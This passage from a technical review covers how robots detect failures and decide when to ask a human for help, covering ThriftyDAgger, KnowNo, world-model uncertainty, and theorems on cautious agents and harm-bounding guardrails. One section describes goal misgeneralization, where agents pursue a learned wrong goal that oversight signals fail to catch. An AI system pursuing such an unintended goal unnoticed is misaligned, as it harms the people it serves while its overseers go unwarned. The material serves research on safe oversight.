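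| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Changed appearance or physics in simulations | AUC of 0.51 to 0.99 or more | 1% or less | 0 to 113 steps |
| Domberg and Schildbach | Changed gravity, a faulty joint, a blow to a quadcopter | Visible peaks, no rate | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ward and colleagues | Mistakes in handling cables | 95% of 9 runs | 12% of 7 runs | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues | 20 types of surgical failure | 95.6% of 320 runs | 2.5% of 80 runs | 0.98 seconds |
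| Zhang and colleagues | Failures in long simulated tasks | Balanced accuracy of 0.78 to 0.94 | Included in balanced accuracy | Not part of the score |
| Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues | Corrupted sensors | Task score only | Not measured | Not measured |

The detectors are meant to detect different events. Zollicoffer and colleagues want an alarm whenever the environment changes, even if the change is unlimited oxygen in a video game. Whether a change is dangerous is a separate problem. Huang and colleagues want an alarm only when the robot fails, so a detector could do well on one test and badly on the other.

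The false-alarm rates in the surgical and cable studies are for whole runs, while the 1% in the simulations appears to be for single steps, which is a much looser standard. The surgical study set its thresholds to permit a 5% rate and the cable study 15%, while Zhang and colleagues chose whichever rate gave each detector the best balanced accuracy.

Delays can't be ranked either, even after converting steps to seconds. In the simulations, the delay is counted from when a change becomes observable, but in the surgical study it is counted from when human annotators judged that the failure began. The surgical average also leaves out missed failures, so a detector that missed all the slow cases would appear faster. *ReAP* (2026) avoids this by giving every missed failure the longest possible delay.

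The most trustworthy comparisons are between scores tested on the same runs, such as Huang and colleagues' backward score and plain prediction error, which differed by 76 percentage points. Uncertainty gave opposite results in the cable and surgical studies, so even these comparisons may not carry over to another robot. A developer would therefore need to test several scores on their own robot, using failures that its own policy produces.

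## When should a robot ask a person for help?

A robot can use a detector to recognize that something is wrong, but often only a person can fix it. With human-gated help, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they think it necessary. This needs no detector, but the person can do little else and can't practically watch ten robots at once. With robot-gated help, the robot works unwatched and calls a person when a signal crosses a threshold, so this approach depends on how reliably the signal shows that help is needed.

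Help can rescue the current task and also give the robot an example to learn from, so that it needs less help later.

### Early systems that asked

Many robots learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. If such a robot drifts into a situation that no demonstration covers, it has nothing to imitate. DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm from 2011, has a person provide the right actions for situations the robot itself gets into and adds them to the training data. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes the robot-gated methods that grew out of it, in which the robot decides when to ask for help. SafeDAgger (2017) estimates how far the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's and calls the supervisor if the gap is large. EnsembleDAgger (2019) uses novelty, measured by how much the actions chosen by several policies differ.

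Hoque and colleagues argue that neither novelty nor the difference between the robot's action and the supervisor's shows how precise the robot has to be. A large difference is harmless while a gripper moves through empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp. A familiar situation, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth, can also be difficult. They therefore estimate the chance of failure as well as novelty.

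### ThriftyDAgger step by step

1. Measure novelty. Developers train several policies on different random samples of the supervisor's actions. The program calculates the variance of each component of the policies' proposed actions and averages these variances.
2. Estimate risk. A network Q estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal, with a discount for success that lies further in the future. The risk is 1 − Q.
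3. Set thresholds from a budget. The supervisor chooses the share of time steps at which the robot should ask, such as 1%. The program then sets each threshold at the value that 1% of the robot's past states exceeded.
4. Ask if either novelty or risk is above its threshold.
5. Hand control back only when the robot's proposed action is close to what the person is doing and the risk is below its median over past states.
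6. After each episode, retrain the policy with the person's actions included.

Suppose the delivery robot's risk exceeded 0.8 in 1% of its past states and had a median of 0.2 (these figures are invented). If its risk rises to 0.85, it calls for help. If the risk then falls to 0.5, the person stays in control, because the robot takes over again only when the risk is below 0.2. The gap between the two thresholds prevents control from passing back and forth every few seconds. A thermostat works similarly when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21.

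With a budget, the supervisor doesn't have to tune thresholds by hand, but the budget limits requests only approximately. In a simulated test with a budget of 1%, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the budget. The thresholds also depend on how a state ranks among past states, not on how dangerous it is, so a robot that does well everywhere would still ask for help in its worst 1% of states.

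ThriftyDAgger's novelty signal is the variance among the actions that several policies propose, so it measures uncertainty about what to do. A world-model ensemble's disagreement is the same kind of variance, but it measures uncertainty about what will happen. On ice, all the delivery robot's policies might propose braking one metre before the kerb. The novelty score would then be close to zero, even though braking there no longer works. If half the policies steered left around a lamp post and half steered right, the score would be high even though both routes are safe.

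### What a request costs

Hoque and colleagues measure supervisor burden, the human time and attention that requests use up, as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the expected number of times per episode that control passes to the supervisor, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the time the supervisor spends controlling it on each occasion.

Suppose switching takes 20 seconds. A robot that asks for 5 seconds of help six times takes up 6 × (20 + 5) = 150 seconds of the person's time. One that asks for 30 seconds of help twice takes up 2 × (20 + 30) = 100 seconds, although the person controls it for twice as long in total. The formula leaves out the time the person spends watching the robot, which is the main burden of human-gated help.

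In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The table includes HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to intervene, and LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that encourages longer interventions. The success rate when the robot acts alone shows how much the policy learned from help during training, and the last column shows how well it did when it could still get help.

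| Method | Interventions per training episode | Human actions per training episode | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% | 18 of 20 |

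Both signals mattered for learning. Novelty seems to have mattered more for rescuing the task, since removing the risk signal reduced successes by only two out of 20, which could be chance.

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the supervisor least often of the four full methods but kept them occupied the longest. By the burden formula, its burden is lower than SafeDAgger's if a switch takes more than about 8 time steps, but lower than LazyDAgger's only if a switch takes more than about 52.

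Hoque and colleagues tested that with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had no time for the game.

| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Average robot idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
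| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game | Not reported |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and participants found 58% more pairs. They also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. The study was small and used one task, but it suggests that a robot's requests can be better timed than the interventions of a person who has to watch three robots at once. (A supervisor with many more robots may become overloaded even by well-timed requests.)

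The difference was smaller on a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs. After training, ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, and both succeeded every time with help.

### Asking on the strength of a predicted future

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sirius-Fleet, which uses a world model to decide when to call a person. The model takes only recent camera images as input, not a planned action, so it forecasts where the robot's current behavior is leading but can't compare alternatives.

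The program samples 20 possible futures and applies two checks to them. A failure classifier, trained on the moments before people took over in the past, scores each predicted state. The other check measures how far the predicted states lie from clusters of familiar ones. If either check predicts an anomaly, the system alerts a person, who watches the robot and decides whether to take control. The threshold for unfamiliar states loosens as a task needs fewer interventions, so the robot asks less often as it improves.

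Liu and colleagues ran the system for three rounds on 12 groups of simulated kitchen tasks and 10 tasks with a real robot arm. People watched everything in the first round and responded only to alerts after that. The policy's success rate without human help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robot. With help, it stayed above 95% in both.

On five of the simulated tasks, Sirius-Fleet had more successes than ThriftyDAgger and two other methods, both overall and relative to the human effort involved. Liu and colleagues report that ThriftyDAgger's risk network needed a lot of data and didn't track task progress accurately. They also compared their system's alerts with when a person watching the whole run chose to step in. Agreement ranged from 45% to 99% across tasks, and using both checks always matched the person better than using one.

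Sirius-Fleet checks whether the world model's predicted futures look bad or unfamiliar, but it assumes those predictions are right and doesn't measure the model's uncertainty. Its familiarity check could therefore miss the kind of error in Seo and colleagues' car simulation, where the model wrongly predicted a return to familiar conditions. Sirius-Fleet's tests also involved only five operators and slow tasks in which a person could easily correct the robot by remote control.

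### Asking what the person meant

A robot may also need help because an instruction is ambiguous. If someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, accurately predicting what would happen when each is heated doesn't show which one the person meant.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model writes four candidates for the robot's next step, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each of the five. Conformal prediction then determines how probable an option must be to remain under consideration. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

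The threshold comes from 400 example scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. Suppose the developers want the set to include the correct option in 85% of scenarios. If the model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.2 in 85% of the examples, the threshold is about 0.2. (The program requires slightly more than 85% of the examples, to allow for their limited number.) If the model then gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.50 and the metal one 0.40, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.03, only the plastic bowl stays in, so the robot acts without asking.

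If new scenarios resemble the examples, KnowNo guarantees a limit on how often the correct option is missing, but not on how often the robot asks needlessly. A weak language model makes the robot ask more often but doesn't break the guarantee. In the kitchen test, the plan was correct in 87% of scenarios with both Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the robot asked in 67% of scenarios with PaLM 2 and would have asked in 86% with GPT-3.5.

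That guarantee covers the plan but not its execution. With PaLM 2, the kitchen robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately.

In a test where the robot sorted toy food over several steps, it completed 74% of trials with help, against a target of 75%, and 38% without help. It asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might ask less often.

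### Reading hesitation in a robot policy

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Some produce movements as a string of tokens, much as a language model produces words, assigning each token a probability. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses these probabilities to decide when a VLA called π0-FAST should ask for help.

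For each token, the program records the entropy, the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A small transformer takes the whole sequence as input and outputs the probability that the robot needs help. Karli and colleagues trained one version on labels showing whether each step's action contributed to the task, and another on labels showing only whether the whole episode succeeded.

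Under familiar conditions, the version trained with step labels classified 89% of steps correctly. Conformal thresholds on a single uncertainty score classified only 46% to 50% correctly, mostly because they triggered too many requests for help. The pattern of uncertainty over a sequence therefore seems to contain more information than its overall level. The version trained with episode labels rarely requested help unnecessarily, but it detected only 19% of the steps where an annotator thought the robot needed help.

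The choice of labels also affected timing. In failed episodes, the version with step labels first requested help at step 5.6 on average, and the other version at step 7.9. In successful episodes, where any request was unnecessary, the version with step labels requested help 0.71 times on average, and the other version 0.12 times. All versions did worse when objects were new or in new positions. These tests compared requests with labels, so they don't show how often a person's help would have saved the task.

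INSIGHT's signal comes from the policy and doesn't predict what will happen. It may also fail to separate noise from ignorance. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes that the entropy of a policy's tokens is largely aleatoric, since demonstrators may have performed the same movement in many ways. A learned predictor may partly correct for this. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), such a predictor balanced success against requests for help better than action entropy did.

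Requests for help can also guide data collection. *RECALL* (2026) uses INSIGHT to find uncertain states and collects new demonstrations from those states. Demonstrations from the first uncertain state in each run were as useful as demonstrations from all the uncertain states, so a robot may need to interrupt its teacher only once per run.

### The Munich robot that stops and waits

In the Technical University of Munich press release *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, 2026), Ralf Römer describes a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model that stops and waits for a person when it isn't sure what to do. The researchers then work through the movement with the robot and retrain it on the cases where it was uncertain, which reduces the training required by up to 20%. The robot stores what it learns in add-on modules called adapters so that new skills don't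 overwrite old ones. The adapters probably come from *CLARE* (2026).

The uncertainty signal probably comes from *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), since the lead researchers and the retraining strategy match. Flow-based policies start with random numbers, called noise, and change them in small steps until they describe a movement. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and speed of the change. To measure uncertainty, Römer and colleagues train a small ensemble of these policies, run them from the same noise and add up the squared differences between their velocities, giving later steps more weight.

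For ideal velocities, this sum provably equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' distributions of movements. If both policies have the same distribution, with left and right equally likely around a lamp post, the divergence is zero even when a sample from one goes left and a sample from the other goes right. The signal therefore suits tasks with several good solutions better than the variance of single proposed actions does.

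In experiments, it detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. On three real tasks, choosing demonstrations where the policies disagreed raised the average success rate from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations. These figures don't show how often the Munich robot stops unnecessarily.

The signal is again disagreement within an ensemble of policies. But Römer and colleagues also applied it to a world-action model, which predicts future observations together with its actions. There, the disagreement can include different predictions of what will happen.

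### Act, ask or learn

A person can answer a question in a few seconds, but demonstrating a movement takes more effort. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a four-stage system designed to request the right kind of help.

1. The policy proposes ten possible movements.
2. A DreamerV3 world model predicts the images that would follow from each.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole".
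4. A second vision-language model compares the descriptions with the instruction and gives each a probability, along with "none of the above". Conformal prediction determines which options remain.

If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and learns from the correction.

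The second model tends to be overconfident. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements would put it in the right-hand hole. If simply asked to choose, the model might accept the right-hand hole because it is the only option. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the person might mean, estimate the probability of each meaning and judge the movements separately under each meaning. The possibility that the person is left-handed then adds to the probability of "none of the above".

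The next table shows the average share of each run during which a person intervened.

| Task | Act, ask or learn | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a table leg | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 6% | 20% | 27% |

The robot asked for help most often with EnsembleDAgger, partly because the system's policies could differ even when all of their movements would have succeeded. However, the comparison counts each question as one step of human effort, no matter how long the person takes to read and answer it, which favors the new system.

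Asking questions also raised the robot's success rate. When instructions in the cup task were ambiguous, the robot succeeded in 50% of 20 trials when it never asked, 65% when it could ask, and 80% after it had also learned from corrections.

Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of them are correct, and they suggest including the model's uncertainty in future work. Without an uncertainty estimate, the delivery robot could wrongly predict that it will stop before the icy kerb, describe that prediction accurately, find that it matches the instruction and drive on without asking. Ensemble disagreement could give the robot another reason to ask, at least if the models in the ensemble disagree when the surface is unfamiliar.

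### A wrong goal may cause no alarm

A robot can know what will happen and how to act, and still pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the robot learned a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in use.

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps towards a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers move the coin, the agent often runs past it to the end. Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask a supervisor for help and compared several rules for when it should ask. Performance consistently improved when the agent could ask for help. But under the rules that used its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't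 represent the coin at all, in which case it couldn't have been used to predict that the agent was about to miss the coin.

That agent had no world model, and even a perfect one might not have raised an alarm. A world model predicts the next state, p(s′ | s, a), from the current state and the action, but not the intended goal. If the customer had wanted something else and the robot had acted the same way, disagreement, prediction error and surprise would all have been the same.

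Suppose every customer in the delivery robot's training data happened to have a blue door, and its policy learned to deliver to blue doors instead of the address on the parcel. On a new street, the robot has a parcel for number 12, which has a green door, and number 14 next door has a blue one. Its world model was trained on plenty of doors in both colors, and it correctly predicts that the robot will turn in at number 14 and put the parcel down. The ensemble's predictions agree and the images match them, so uncertainty and surprise stay low, and the robot delivers the parcel to the wrong house without asking anyone.

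An alarm may still go off sometimes, because the intended goal and the learned goal often lead to different actions when something in the environment changes. A coin in the middle of a level would probably cause a large prediction error in a world model that reconstructs images. The agent could then ask for help, and a person might notice that it was heading the wrong way. The members of an ensemble that predicts rewards might also disagree about whether the address or the door matters, but both explanations fit the training data equally well, so all the members could learn the same shortcut.

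To detect a wrong goal reliably, the robot needs information about what people want. Sirius-Fleet gets some of this information from past human takeovers, and KnowNo gets some from scenarios in which people marked the correct option. Yuan and colleagues' system compares each predicted outcome with the instruction. If it predicted that a parcel would end up outside number 14 when the instruction was to deliver it to number 12, it could reject the plan before the robot set off. An accurate world model would then help reveal the wrong goal, even though the model's error signals stayed low.

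## What can be proved about caution and asking for help?

Experiments can show that a robot that asks for help succeeded in most of its trials, but they can't rule out a rare disaster. A few theorems give an upper bound on the chance of disaster, under assumptions that are hard to meet.

### When one mistake is final

Learning theory usually measures regret, which is how much less reward an agent collects than a good reference policy would have. An algorithm counts as successful if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This permits any number of early mistakes, as long as the agent can make up for them later. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lists the usual assumptions that make this possible: no single reward is too low, the agent starts afresh after each episode, or it can get from any state to any other. None of these assumptions holds for a delivery robot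 that could be destroyed by a truck.

Without such an assumption, an agent can't reliably avoid permanently bad outcomes by trial and error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related result, that agents guaranteed to eventually approach optimal behavior must try everything, so every conceivable event, including their own destruction, either happens or becomes impossible for them to bring about.

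A cautious agent therefore needs another source of information. In most of these theorems, that source is a mentor, meaning a person or trusted policy that can choose an action when the agent asks.

### Taking the worst plausible model seriously

In the simplest case, the agent has a finite list of candidate models, and exactly one of them is right. It acts only when all the remaining candidates give the same answer. Otherwise it asks, and then discards every candidate that was wrong. Each question eliminates at least one candidate, so with three candidates the agent asks at most twice and never makes a mistake. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) cites this result and a second one, for an agent that is allowed one mistake. With 1,000 candidates, allowing that mistake reduces the number of questions the agent could need from 999 to about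 63.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many candidates, which may predict probabilities. Their agent works as follows.

1. Give every candidate world model a starting weight. After each observation, multiply each weight by the probability the model gave to that observation, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Collect models in order of weight until their total exceeds a level β, such as 95%.
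3. Value each policy by its lowest expected return among the collected models, and choose the policy for which this value is highest.
4. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculate the return the mentor would get. Ask the mentor to act if this beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

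Suppose the delivery robot has three candidate models of the snow. (The weights and returns are invented, with returns scaled from 0 to 1.)

| Candidate model | Weight | Return, salted street | Return, short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow grips like wet pavement | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Snow is slippery but passable | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Crossing the snow destroys the robot | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |

A robot that averaged over the models would value the short cut at 0.735 and take it. With β = 0.9, the set contains only the first two models, the short cut's worst return is 0.7, and the robot still takes it. With β = 0.96, the set also includes the third model, the short cut's worst return drops to 0, and the robot takes the street.

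The robot may also ask the mentor for help. If it draws the first world model and a mentor who would take the short cut, the mentor's return is 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the robot would get by taking the street. The robot asks if this difference exceeds a random margin. If the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, one of Cohen and Hutter's suggestions, the probability of asking is 10%. A safe crossing with the mentor steering rules out the third model, and the robot can use the short cut from then on, but if the third model is right, the crossing destroys the robot.

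The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the robot sliding into traffic. The chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time by an action of its own is at most

(1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the starting weight of a gloomy twin of the true model. The twin matches the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can separate the two, so their weights stay in the same proportion. The true model's weight is also unlikely to collapse, since the chance that it ever falls to a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. If β is high enough, the twin therefore stays in the set, and any plan that causes E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or asks.

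Nobody has to describe E in advance or even be able to recognize it. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is 0.001, keeping the chance below 1% requires a β of 99.999%. Letting the mentor act for an initial period helps because it raises the true model's weight before the agent takes over.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero, but they give no limit on how long either takes. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

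The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- The true world is one of the candidate models, and so is its twin for each event the agent should avoid.
- The mentor's policy is one of the candidate mentor models.
- Every reward the agent actually receives is above some positive minimum, so a value of zero occurs only in imagined disasters.

The mentor must choose an action whenever the agent asks, and must not cause the disaster, but doesn't have to spot danger in the agent's plans. This is an advantage over relying on a supervisor who watches and intervenes, because a person may reliably avoid a trap without recognizing a plan that leads into it.

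The first assumption is mild if the list contains every computable world model, but then nobody can calculate the weights in practice. MOPO's lower bound has a similar weakness because it holds only if the error estimate is never too low.

### Learning from similar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without a list of world models. Their agent relies on local generalization, the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

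|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, π is the mentor's policy, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two situations, and L is a constant. If L is 0.5 and today's frost is at a distance of 0.02 from frost on which the mentor braked early, copying the mentor lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

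This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose L is 1, situations lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the robot makes a million decisions. An adversary cuts the line into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The mentor always knows which is safe, but an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. A robot that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that for any algorithm whose rate of asking falls to zero, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1 as the number of decisions grows.

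The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. "Brake early below some temperature" qualifies because a few answers narrow down the threshold, as long as an adversary can't pick each temperature exactly. The adversary's 10,000 independent sections don't qualify. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action and usually follows its prediction. It asks for help when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor, when asked, chose the predicted action, and also at random now and then. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As the planned number of decisions grows, the rate of asking and the total (not average) extra risk relative to the mentor both approach zero.

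A robot can avoid catastrophe by never leaving its depot, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to earning reward in a world with irreversible actions. They measure regret by comparing the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned on its own path. If the agent gets permanently stuck in a bad state that the mentor would have avoided, the lost reward adds to its regret at every later step. Their algorithm's average regret and rate of asking for help still approach zero.

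They approach it very slowly, though. If situations have n dimensions, the bound on the rate of asking shrinks with the number of steps T roughly as

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Leaving out constant factors, the upper limit on how often the agent asks for help reaches 10% after 10,000 steps if n is 1. If n is 32, the size of the latent state in Ha and Schmidhuber's early system, this takes 10⁶⁶ steps. A real agent might ask less often, but Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting from existing data could improve the bounds considerably.

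### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut study an agent without a mentor. At each step it either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy that works well in familiar situations. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the reward changes gradually with distance from familiar situations.

They prove that caution is necessary, since an agent that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret if extreme situations are common enough. They also prove that caution has limits. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, the agent can find out whether committing always earns 1 or is ruinous only by committing.

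The algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around familiar situations. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that committing there does harm. Average regret approaches zero if situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Inside the region, the agent still learns from bad experiences, which the theorem allows because the harm they do is limited. The theorem also requires abstaining to be safe at every step, as it is for a delivery robot at its depot but not for one halfway across a road.

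### A bound on the probability of harm

The guarantees so far apply to agents designed to be cautious. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action of any agent and rejects it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The paper assumes that one of the candidate theories is right, but not that we know which. Most of the theories could underestimate the harm, but the highest estimate among them can't be lower than the right theory's estimate.

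Always using the highest estimate would block almost everything, so the guardrail ignores very implausible theories. It keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all likelier ones. The highest estimate among the theories it keeps is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm, at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

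α < δ × (starting weight of the true theory)

Suppose the robot's three models put the chance of harm on the short cut at 0.1%, 2% and 90%. The weighted average is about 5%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail drops the third model and estimates 2%. But if any of the three models could be true and the weights in the table are the starting weights, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The guardrail then keeps all three models, and the bound is 90%.

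Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a high α, explosions were frequent. With an intermediate α, the guardrail performed much like one that used the weighted average. When an action's true harm probability was 50%, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated it. The limit on each action's harm probability also matters, because the risk accumulates over an episode. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. An agent that took a 10% risk on all 25 steps of an episode would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

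### Does an ensemble meet the assumptions?

An ensemble of neural networks is the practical substitute for a list of weighted models. It needs little enough computation to run on a robot, and a planner can easily use the most pessimistic prediction in the ensemble. However, it doesn't satisfy the assumptions of any of these theorems.

Nothing guarantees that one of the five networks is right, and if they all make the same mistake, taking the worst prediction doesn't help. Such shared errors are common and are covered in their own section. The ensemble also lacks pessimistic models that fit the recordings equally well but predict disaster after an untried action, because training rewards only fit to the recordings. MOReL's HALT state is a crude substitute, but it applies only where the networks disagree. Adding more networks of the same kind wouldn't necessarily help. Bengio and colleagues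 note that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent samples, the weights settle on the theories closest to it. A theory that is closest to the truth on ordinary days can still make wrong predictions about ice.

Second, the ensemble doesn't measure similarity as the theorems of Plaut and his co-authors require. Their agent doesn't need to know L or how situations are encoded, but it must be able to compute the distance to the nearest earlier example, and small distances must mean small differences in risk. They compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. Disagreement between networks often rises with distance from the data, but no known constant relates disagreement to danger. If the robot's encoder gives black ice and wet pavement nearly the same latent state, distance between latent states doesn't meet the requirement either.

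Third, the mentor has to come from outside the ensemble and answer before the agent acts, which may be impossible once the robot is sliding towards the kerb. The mentor must also be almost always safe, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) relaxes the requirement for a safe mentor by having the agent learn to correct a fallible expert's answers. Its regret bound grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, but the bound assumes a limit on the loss in any one round, so it doesn't cover irreparable mistakes.

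An agent that stops asking for help can't benefit from even a perfect mentor. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) analyses a learner that finds out whether its own answer was right only when it defers to an expert. If it becomes too confident early on, it stops deferring and no longer gets the feedback that would have corrected it. An ensemble whose networks agree on a wrong answer could get stuck in the same way. The random questions in the algorithms of Plaut and his co-authors offer some protection, and an engineer could add them to any robot because they don't depend on the networks disagreeing. But the first random question may come too late to prevent an accident, for example on black ice.

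## Why can a world model be confidently wrong?

A world model's estimated uncertainty may be low because the model has learned from many similar situations. It may also be low because every model in the ensemble makes the same error, because of how training shapes the prediction, or because a rollout has returned to familiar states by mistake. The last three causes need different checks, and a larger ensemble doesn't fix any of them.

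### Five models that share a mistake

Suppose the delivery robot's five models have learned about braking on dry and wet pavement, and the robot comes to black ice, which looks wet. The models make the same five predictions as on dry pavement, with an average of 0.50 metres per second and a variance of 0.00025, so no alarm goes off. But the true speed is 1.25 metres per second, so the average prediction is wrong by 0.75, about 47 times the standard deviation of the five predictions.

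To see why disagreement misses this, split each model's error into a part b that all K models share and a part of its own, with variance v. If the separate parts are independent and average zero, then

expected disagreement = v

expected squared error of the average prediction = b² + v/K

The shared error b moves every prediction by the same amount, so it cancels out of the disagreement. Adding models shrinks v/K but leaves b² unchanged, and a hundred models with the same shared error would still predict roughly 0.50.

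The shared part can come from anything the models have in common, such as their recordings, architecture or encoder. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found that the five "models" in a published system for a four-legged robot are five small output networks on one large shared network. Each has 89% of its parameters in common with the others. Singh also trained ensembles with and without this sharing. One step ahead, the squared error was 7.6 times what the ensemble's spread implied with a shared network, and 2.6 times with separately trained models. Separate training therefore helps, but it doesn't remove the overconfidence. (The comparison used only four independent test trajectories.)

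For yes-or-no predictions, developers can count shared mistakes directly. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines "average wrong agreement" as the share of comparisons between two models in which both give the same wrong answer. If all five of the robot's models predict that it will stop before the icy kerb but it doesn't, all ten pairs are wrong together and the score is 1. Developers need the true answers to calculate the score, so they can use it to test an ensemble on winter recordings but not to warn the robot on the street.

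### A sharp prediction without experience behind it

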